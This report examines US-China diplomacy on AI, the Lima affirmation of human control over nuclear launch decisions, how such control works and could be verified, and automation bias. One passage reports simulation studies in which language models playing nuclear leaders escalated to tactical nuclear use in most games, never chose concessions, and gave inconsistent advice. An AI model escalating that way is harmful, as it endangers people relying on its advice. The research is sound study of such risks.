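Chinese officials announced that the talks would continue, although the Americans later described the Chinese as uninterested in AI safety. Beijing may have had other reasons to continue. McGuire writes that it has long wanted such a dialogue because it sees one as a route to American technology. Promising more talks without setting a date also did not oblige China to do anything soon. The talks did not resume while Biden was president, although he and Xi did reach their nuclear understanding in November.

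### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments made more progress at the UN General Assembly in New York, where each co-sponsored the other's nonbinding resolution on AI.

| | American-led resolution | Chinese-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, by consensus |
| Co-sponsors | 123, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
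| Main subject | Safe AI in the service of development | Helping poorer countries to build and use AI |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

American diplomats circulated their draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) on 11 March with 55 sponsors, not including China. One of the officials who briefed reporters before the Geneva talks said the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the wording. China had joined the sponsors by the day of adoption, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

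The American draft encourages governments to identify and test for risks before companies release a system, and to develop ways to label AI-generated content. It also calls on governments not to use systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is mostly about training, infrastructure and money for developing countries.

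The Chinese text reflects some compromise. Its sponsors adopted the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and most of its definition, but left out the requirement that such systems preserve privacy. They also did not get everything Yang had asked for in Geneva. The resolution gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" in international development cooperation, a much smaller role than leading the governance of AI.

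Chinese diplomats got a line into the resolution calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, applied it to the United States on the day the General Assembly adopted the resolution. He thanked the United States for its positive role, then attacked a ten-day-old Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. American diplomats could accept the line because it names no country and doesn't define discrimination. The resolution also calls for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so the technology's owner can refuse.

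Both resolutions leave out the subjects on which the two governments most needed an understanding. The American draft covers only systems "in the non-military domain", and the Chinese resolution "does not touch" military uses. Neither limits the most powerful models or creates a body to inspect them. Consensus among 193 governments was possible partly because the resolutions required so little of them. Fu did say that the military side was very important and that China broadly supported the idea of a separate resolution on it.

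The Geneva talks deserve little credit for this. The Assembly adopted the American resolution almost eight weeks before the talks and the Chinese one seven weeks after them. The two governments had no serious disagreement on the subject of the Chinese resolution.

### Was a first meeting worth having?

A week after the Geneva talks, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, argued in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that they were worthwhile. With relations so tense, he thought it was a good sign that the officials had met at all, and he valued the precedent for later talks more than anything said at the meeting. He proposed that the two countries discuss human control of nuclear weapons next.

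Another argument for the talks is that they provide information. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former officials saying that such meetings give Washington a view of China's advances and vulnerabilities. By this argument, a meeting can be useful even if the two sides agree on nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concedes that the Geneva talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress" but still supports official talks, because a dangerous model from any country can do harm anywhere.

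Center and McGuire are the main sources for the view that the Geneva talks lacked substance, although neither rejects talking to China altogether. Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official, doubted that meetings were the right measure of success. "It's not about the meeting," she said in the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024). She defined success as the United States and its allies innovating faster and setting the standards. Lucero thought that both governments were giving "lip service to dialogue" and had more confidence in unofficial meetings of experts. One such meeting took place in Thailand at the same time as the Geneva talks, and DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes it as the deeper of the two.

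The Americans lost very little by attending, since they conceded nothing. But the argument that talks are useful because each side learns about the other is weaker for this meeting than for talks in general. The main thing the American delegates seem to have learned is that Chinese officials cared more about chips than about runaway AI, and Bishop's readers had known roughly that since the previous November. The Chinese delegates heard that export controls were not negotiable, which American officials had told reporters four days earlier. Both sides may have learned more than this in seven hours of private discussion, but no one who was there has said so publicly.

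Harjani's argument about precedent depended on a second meeting. Biden had eight months left in office after Geneva, and his officials never held one.

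## What did Biden and Xi affirm about nuclear weapons in November 2024?

Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promised to change what his armed forces were doing, and the sentence both governments published does not mention AI. Yet American officials spent about a year getting China to agree to it.

### One sentence in three official texts

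According to the AI paragraph of the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also "stressed the need to consider carefully the potential risks" of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". This second commitment does not rule out any use of the technology, since every military would call its own AI work prudent.

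China's foreign ministry published two English accounts on 17 November. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is time-stamped 08:28. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a longer list of results issued in the ministry spokesperson's name, followed at 12:04.

| Point | White House readout | Chinese main readout | Chinese overview |
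|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Human control of nuclear use | The leaders "affirmed" the need for it | The presidents "stressed" the need for it | The presidents "affirmed" the need for it |
| Military AI | A "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | A "prudent and responsible attitude" |
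| Position | Fifth of eight paragraphs | Third paragraph from the end | Among the "common understandings", before the disagreements |

All three texts contain the words "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The overview follows the American paragraph almost point by point, and the small differences look like those between two translations of the same agreed points. Jake Sullivan didn't dispute a reporter's remark that the two sides had obviously negotiated the statement ahead of time. The two governments' accounts therefore match much more closely for the Lima affirmation than for the Geneva talks.

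Each government put the shared sentence in its own readout and chose the text around it, so this was still not a joint statement, although Sullivan (2026) calls it one in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. The Chinese government gave the sentence much less prominence. In the main Chinese-language readout, which Xinhua published under the bylines of Han and Yang, the nuclear point is only the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance, UN resolutions and international cooperation. The clause reads *ying weichi you renlei kongzhi he wuqi shiyong de jueding*, or roughly "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons".

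In the Chinese readout, that clause comes only after Xi's seven lessons from the past four years, his four "red lines" for Washington, and his positions on Taiwan, cyberattacks, the South China Sea, Ukraine and Korea. Neither the Chinese text nor its English translation mentions the risks of AI or its military use. The nuclear sentence was more prominent in the American readout because little else there was new. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the American readout largely repeated the previous year's from Woodside and identified the nuclear sentence as the one notable development.

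### An American request

The idea came from the United States. In a June 2023 speech on nuclear policy, Sullivan proposed a global accord barring AI programs from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to the Deccan Herald. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022.

On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match that pledge. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he told reporters, according to Fox News. He said such a statement would be especially welcome in a "P5 context", The News International reported. The P5 are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and the only countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

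The request was awkward for Beijing because China would have had to adopt a position that three Western governments had already announced, and leave Russia on its own. Sullivan writes that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and that talks with Washington on AI and nuclear security would "open daylight" between Moscow and Beijing.

It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits them with producing the Lima affirmation, but a news report from Lima in Dawn says they were not believed to have touched on who or what decides to use nuclear weapons. The delegates in Geneva had reportedly shared a general wish to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer, which is less than discussing a text.

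The affirmation more likely came through Sullivan's own channel to Wang Yi than through the Geneva talks. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, says that Sullivan raised AI safety with Wang and that the presidents also discussed it. Officials who met in Geneva could have done preparatory work, but the delegation there had no defence officials, and a sentence about nuclear weapons in a presidential readout needed approval from much more senior officials.

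### Two refusals in the summer of 2024

Four months before the Lima meeting, China broke off the talks where one would normally expect the two countries to negotiate a nuclear understanding. American and Chinese officials had held arms control talks on 6 November 2023, and Washington wanted another round. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. The ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

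Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists the packages that the State Department had approved since the November meeting:

| Announced | Package | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Military electronics and support | $300 million |
| February 2024 | Military electronics and support | $75 million |
| 5 June 2024 | F-16 spare and repair parts | $300 million |
| 18 June 2024 | Drones and loitering munitions | $360 million |

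These total just over $1 billion, though approval does not always lead to delivery. In April, Congress had also set aside $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan. State Department spokesperson Matthew Miller replied that China's decision "undermines strategic stability" and made an arms race more likely.

Beijing had used the same tactic in August 2022, when it suspended climate talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. This time, Chinese officials were evidently willing to keep talking about AI while refusing to talk about nuclear weapons. In late August 2024, six weeks after Lin's announcement, Wang agreed with Sullivan that the AI dialogue should have a second round.

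China also refused to endorse a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul on 10 September. Representatives of 96 countries attended. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*, 61 countries endorsed the blueprint and 30, including China, did not.

Headlines made China's refusal look worse than it was. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) makes the blueprint sound like a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, but it was a non-binding document about military AI in general. China had endorsed a more modest "call to action" at the previous summit, in The Hague in 2023. According to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, officials described the Seoul text as more action-oriented.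 So China may have objected to parts of the blueprint that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

The Seoul text's nuclear clause was also broader than the one Xi later accepted in Lima. As quoted in AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), it calls for "human control and involvement for all actions... concerning nuclear weapons employment". "All actions" could include much of the work before and after a launch order, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could therefore reject the Seoul text in September and affirm the Lima one in November without contradicting itself, although that doesn't prove that the difference in wording was the reason.

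### Why did Beijing move?

Nearly everything known about the bargaining comes from the American side. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) refers to "months of reported resistance" before the two leaders agreed. Sullivan wrote in January 2026 that the sentence had taken "more than a year" of negotiation. A month later he said "nearly a year" in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026). Both figures fit a negotiation that started around the time of the Woodside summit, which took place a year and a day before the Lima meeting.

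Gewirtz gives the fullest explanation. He says Beijing at first gave the Americans "a cold shoulder" on AI safety because it resented the export controls and saw the subject as part of an intensifying competition. It later saw little downside in discussing AI, and noticed that other countries were looking to the two most powerful ones for leadership. He leaves open "whether we wore them down or won them over". His explanation is about AI talks in general, not the nuclear sentence specifically, but it fits that sentence well.

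China agreed in Lima after refusing in Seoul partly because the Lima statement involved only two countries, which suited a government that wants Washington to treat it as an equal. In Seoul, it would have been one of 62 countries endorsing a document that the United States supported. The Lima wording was also narrower. Both governments presented the sentence as part of their discussion of AI, so Xi could agree to it without restarting the arms-control talks he had suspended over Taiwan.

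The American election may have contributed to the agreement. Trump had won eleven days earlier, and Xi used the meeting to offer the incoming administration a "smooth transition". An agreement with the outgoing president that required little of China would have made that offer look more sincere. This is a guess about motive, though, and the presidents could equally have announced the agreement then because they had no other meeting at which to do so.

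China probably did not agree to the nuclear sentence in exchange for concessions on chips. Xi spent much of his opening remarks on technology and attacked US export controls as "small yard, high fences," according to Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Washington coined the phrase, with "fence" in the singular. Biden defended the controls, and Sullivan said his team would urge its successors to keep them. Neither government has mentioned China receiving anything concrete in return for the sentence.

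### What did Sullivan claim that day?

After the meeting, Sullivan told reporters in Lima that this was the first time the United States and China had made this statement, according to the White House transcript. He called it important for both AI and nuclear doctrine, but described it mainly as a beginning. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control of the decision was a "straightforward proposition" from which to build.

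When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was concerned about a longer-term danger, because two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI had been unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces".

When asked whether he was talking about arms control, he said he meant nuclear risk reduction, the practices that help governments avoid mistakes and miscalculation. Arms control, he said, concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He was "not projecting" that China would take further steps. He would not explain why Beijing had changed its mind since Seoul, saying, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

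Another reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he replied. He said the incoming team would make its own decisions, though he expected some of Biden's work to continue because "everything doesn't get thrown out".

The presidents affirmed a "need" for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is weaker than a commitment to a policy. The Lima sentence does not keep AI out of the rest of nuclear command, control and communications, such as the warning sensors. Later accounts overstated the agreement. In the PBS interview, Sullivan said the two countries had agreed "as a matter of policy" that they would never hand the decision over to an AI, and the Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that they had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

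### Was the affirmation cheap?

The affirmation required almost no change in American policy. Washington had already made the 2022 pledge, and Dean had repeated it in public six months before Lima. In October 2024 Biden had issued a memorandum on AI in national security, and the rules published with it barred agencies from removing humans from the president's nuclear decisions. Sullivan told PBS that the agreement was "relatively low hanging fruit".

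China probably also gave up little by affirming human control, but the evidence is indirect, because China has not formally described its arsenal and keeps its launch procedures secret. Its official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, and it stores most of its warheads away from their missiles. A country that plans to retaliate after an attack has less use for a machine that can launch within minutes. Xi has also worked to bring the armed forces more firmly under his own control, so it is hard to imagine him giving software the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments spoke of the need to "maintain" human control, which implies that they already had it and suggests that little was at stake.

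China's year of resistance suggests that it saw some drawback to the affirmation, and Sullivan makes a version of this argument when he writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". But the drawback may have been in making the statement, which meant irritating Russia and giving Washington a diplomatic success. The affirmation would be deep only if keeping it meant giving up some use of AI that the Chinese military wanted. The reasons Sullivan gives for the delay, Chinese suspicion of American proposals and the Russian position, are both about making the statement rather than keeping it.

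Keeping the promise could become harder. The Pentagon expected much of China's growing arsenal to be at higher readiness by 2030, according to Dawn. ThePrint adds that China has begun building its next generation of missile submarines and keeps nuclear-armed patrols at sea. These are American estimates, but if they are right, China's leaders will have more reason to speed up their decisions, and automation is one way to do that. A promise China made when it was easy to keep might then have some effect. But it is only a political commitment, and it would probably do little to stop Chinese commanders who came to think that their deterrent depended on automation.

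The case for the affirmation rests more on its novelty than on its effect on conduct. According to USIP, a research institute funded by the US Congress, China had never made such a statement before. Dean had called human control an "extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", and norms of this kind depend heavily on who accepts them. Before Lima, three of the P5, all Western allies, had publicly taken the position. China's affirmation left Russia as the only member that had not. This makes the idea harder to dismiss as a Western demand, and other governments can quote the statement if China ever seems to be moving away from it.

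It is unclear how much weight the norm carries inside China. Beijing published the sentence in Chinese, in its own account of Xi's remarks, so Chinese officials can cite it without seeming to repeat an American position. But it appears as a single clause near the end of a long text, and little in that text would stop an official from treating it as a courtesy to a departing president.

Sullivan thinks the agreement was valuable mostly as a precedent. He told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a breaking of the seal" because it proved that the two governments "could actually do something on AI". His claim is reasonable for 2024, since the presidents had failed to agree on anything of substance about AI at Woodside and their officials had failed again in Geneva. But Biden's officials reached no further agreement with China on AI or nuclear weapons in his remaining nine weeks in office. Sullivan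 says he urged Trump's team during the transition to continue the dialogue, but the two governments did not agree to resume formal talks on AI until 2026.

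## What would human control of a nuclear launch require, and could anyone check it?

The sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A leader makes that decision near the end of a sequence that begins with sensors, and relies on the warning and advice that the earlier steps produce. To control a launch, people would also have to be able to question both. Other governments have no reliable way to confirm that people in a nuclear-armed state can do this.

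### From sensor to silo

The American launch sequence is the best documented. Satellites detect a rocket's heat, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Computers turn these signals into a track and a likely target, and officers at warning centres judge whether the attack looks real. Commanders and advisers then brief the president, who alone can order a launch and legally needs no one's consent. He proves his identity with a code, the Pentagon transmits the order, and the launch crews check it against their own codes before they fire.

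| Step | Who or what acts | Possible use of AI | Lima wording | 2022 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Satellites and radars | Telling missiles from other signals | Outside | "Informing" |
| Interpret | Software | Combining data from many sensors | Outside | "Informing" |
| Assess | Warning officers | Rating how likely an attack is | Outside | "Informing" |
| Advise | Commanders and advisers | Drafting and ranking options | Outside | "Informing" |
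| Decide | The leader | Replacing the leader's judgement | Inside | Inside |
| Authenticate | Command centre and crews | Routing and protecting messages | Outside | "Executing" |
| Carry out | Launch crews | Automating the launch | Outside | "Executing" |

Governments rarely disclose which of these uses they have adopted. In conventional war, AI already helps prepare decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how American commanders used the Maven Smart System against Iran. The software combines sensor data and helps identify targets, and it reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days.

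The most famous case of a person stopping a false nuclear alarm happened at the assessment step. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the sensors. Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons, so a government could replace someone in his job with software and still comply with the Lima wording.

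### How far do the promises reach?

The three Western nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France, promised more in a paper they submitted to the United Nations in 2022. They said they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. That wording covers the sensors that inform a decision and the crews that carry it out. They also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", a subject the Lima sentence does not mention.

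The 2022 pledge lets each government decide which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean anything from a full review to a click on an approval button.

American policy uses nearly the same words. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the critical actions that inform and execute a president's nuclear decisions, and Biden's rules of October 2024 repeated this. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out those decisions, but it set no penalty for ignoring the policy.

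China has published nothing as detailed. Its no-first-use policy should make speed less important, but the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture. Under that posture, China would launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they arrive. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system.

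Chinese officials could describe a launch on warning as retaliation. But if the warning was false, China would have used nuclear weapons first while believing it was keeping its no-first-use pledge. The more its forces depend on early warning, the less protection China gets from a promise of human control that covers only the final decision.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said "in some form" that humans will keep control of nuclear launch decisions, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The list includes Russia but not Israel or North Korea. It gives little information about what the seven have promised for the other steps.

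### Four minutes and one assessment

A machine's output can effectively determine a launch decision that a person formally makes. One test of human control is whether the outcome could have been different if the person had judged the situation differently. A leader who sees only the machine's conclusion and has no time to seek other evidence may have no grounds for refusing to launch, even with the authority to refuse.

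Suppose a warning system reports a missile from a submarine, due to land in 15 minutes. The system takes two minutes to detect and track it, officers take two more to assess it, and getting the leader and advisers onto a call takes three. If a counterstrike has to leave before the missile lands, authenticating, sending and carrying out the order might take the last four. That leaves the leader four minutes to decide. Software has combined all the sensor data into one assessment on the screen, "attack, high confidence".

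How much should the leader believe it? Assume, purely for illustration, that on any day of a severe crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Over 10 million such days:

- There would be 1,000 real attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them.
- There would be 9,999,000 days without an attack, and the system would give a false alarm on 9,999 of them.
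- The chance that an alarm is real would be 990 ÷ (990 + 9,999), or about 9 per cent.

An adviser could truthfully tell the leader that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks. But because real attacks are so rare, ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

A second sensor with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, would confirm about 980 of the real alarms and 10 of the false ones, so the chance that a double alarm is real rises to 99 per cent. This is why the United States looks for confirmation from both satellites and radar. But if the same program interprets both sensors and the fault is in the program, the second confirmation adds no information and the chance stays at 9 per cent, although the leader would still see "high confidence".

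Better software would help by reducing false alarms. If AI cut them to one in every 10,000 days without an attack, about half of all alarms would be real. A ban on AI in early warning could therefore make a mistaken launch more likely. But people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of studies in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

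Human control of a nuclear launch requires time to decide, evidence that has not all passed through the same software, and a real option to wait. Leaders can wait if they know that their weapons would survive a first strike, so submarines and mobile missiles may protect human control as much as any rule about AI.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested for it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

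Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice, which the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

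| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all the easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when given it, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second row is more useful here, because people can follow wrong advice only when they receive it. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, as good training should teach them to do. But they still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, on a task where they could have spotted the mistake.

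The researchers also counted both groups as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably too high, because the number of rounds is close to the total of all easier rounds with AI advice. This suggests that it includes rounds in which people already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

The study can't show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers who already knew more about AI than the public sample, and the two groups took part three years apart. More importantly, a cadet identifying aircraft for a little course credit is in a very different situation from a general with minutes to assess a nuclear attack.

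An earlier experiment suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and the United States. The estimated chance that people would change their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures combine good and bad advice, so they measure reliance on AI, not mistakes. Still, they suggest that a short introductory course could increase officers' trust in AI without improving their judgement.

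People also make fatal mistakes by ignoring machines. Kahn and colleagues recount how the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's identification of it as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification system contributed to three deaths. Simply requiring a person to approve each action would not have prevented either kind of error.

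### What would a language model advise?

Researchers have also tested the advice itself by placing language models in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

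Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Both sides made nuclear threats or signals in 95 per cent of games, but this is a much broader measure than use. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated less extreme choices. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

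Time pressure seemed to affect GPT-5.2 strongly. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, whose stories may explain some of the change. Each model also played only a few games of each type, and each game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged escalation.

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger but simpler test. They asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for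 GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent of answers.

This does not necessarily contradict Payne's results, because the two studies count different things. Payne reports the share of games, each up to 40 turns long, in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once. Jensen and colleagues report the share of single answers. Jensen's models also had no opponent responding to each move. The safest conclusion is that a model's restraint in one kind of test does not predict its behaviour in another.

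The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying for a leader who sees only one assessment and would not know that another run might have produced a different one. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers advising North Korea and about 10 per cent of those advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect differences in doctrine.

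The researchers did not ask human experts the same questions, so no one can say whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. The multiple-choice answers also did not include asking for more information, which may be the best advice in a false alarm. Neither study shows that any government consults such models about nuclear weapons.

### Why is human control so hard to verify?

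Missiles are large, expensive and slow to build. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could count them and watch crews destroy them. In 2021 researchers outside government found China's new missile silos in commercial satellite images. Emissions are harder to measure, but analysts can check official figures against fuel sales, power generation and industrial output, as Myllyvirta does for China.

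Outsiders can observe almost nothing about the software a military uses. A command centre looks the same in satellite images whether officers assess a warning themselves or approve a program's conclusion. A government could show inspectors one version of the software and install another after they left. It would also be unwilling to let a rival examine its real warning software, because anyone who knew how the software identifies an attack might learn how to hide or fake one.

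Even an inspector with the right code would learn only part of what matters, because human control also depends on how much time officers have, what other information they can see, and whether their superiors punish them for doubting the machine. A government may not know this about its own staff, but it could find out by feeding false warnings into drills without telling the officers and recording how often they object, much as the West Point researchers did with aircraft.

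Governments could still offer partial assurance. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on human control and to inform other governments voluntarily of how they carry them out, "without prejudice to national security". American and Chinese officers could go further by explaining to each other in private at which steps their doctrines require a person to act, whether two independent sensors must agree, and who can stop a launch order. Advance notice of missile tests would remove one cause of false alarms. China gave Washington some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

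One objection is that a government could easily lie, and a rival that believed the lie might relax when it should not. Another is that detailed answers would help an attacker. The second concern matters more to China than to the United States, because China has fewer weapons and has long relied on secrecy to protect them. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) points to rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on what the UN effort can achieve.

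These objections mean that such exchanges can't be relied on to catch cheating, but they have less force if the aim is only to learn about each other's safeguards and improve them. Neither government gains from a false alarm on the other side, so each has a reason to describe its safeguards truthfully, at least in outline. Officers who explain their procedures to a rival may also notice gaps in those procedures.

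### The votes of 2025 and 2026

The December 2025 resolution, proposed by Mexico, was the General Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command. Members took note of the Lima affirmation but went well beyond it, demanding human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications. They also cited the broader wording of the 2022 pledge but credited it only to Britain and France.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, Britain and France had made the strongest promise on the same subject in 2022.

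Governments may have voted against the resolution because they objected to a "demand" from states without nuclear weapons, or to the text's references to disarmament, rather than because they opposed human control. China's abstention is consistent with its acceptance of the narrower Lima sentence, but that doesn't prove why it abstained.

American diplomats gave a broader reason for opposing a separate resolution that year on military AI in general. They said it risked creating a global regime to "institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and 5 against, including those of the United States and Russia. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that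 the resolution led to an informal meeting in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, the first on military AI under UN auspices.

Neither government endorsed the non-binding outcome document of the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. RSIS (2026) notes that at least one of them had supported each of the two earlier summit documents. The United States had endorsed the Seoul document in 2024, so it was the American position that changed.

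Thirty-five of the 85 participating countries endorsed the document at the summit (Pandey, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, 2026). The list has since grown to 45, including three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026). Delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The United States and China both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul (Council on Foreign Relations, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*).

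Some governments that avoid the broader principle still support the narrower one. India had abstained on the nuclear resolution, but on 19 October 2026 it told a UN disarmament debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like Biden and Xi, the Indian delegate was referring to the leader's decision, which is one step in the launch sequence.

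## Did the AI understandings survive the change of president?

The Geneva talks did not survive. American and Chinese officials held only one round, in May 2024. In September 2026 the two governments began a different dialogue, led by different people, and agreed to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Neither government is known to have withdrawn the Lima affirmation on nuclear weapons, but Trump and Xi do not appear to have renewed it.

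### Twenty-eight months without talks

In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had "held the first session" of an AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This is the clearest evidence that the Geneva talks had no sequel, since Chinese officials had restarted the numbering instead of counting from Geneva.

AI was a minor subject when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House fact sheet opens with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. Fortune (2025) reported Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed computer chip sales and that China would talk to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, about buying some. In China's account, Xi listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious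 diseases.

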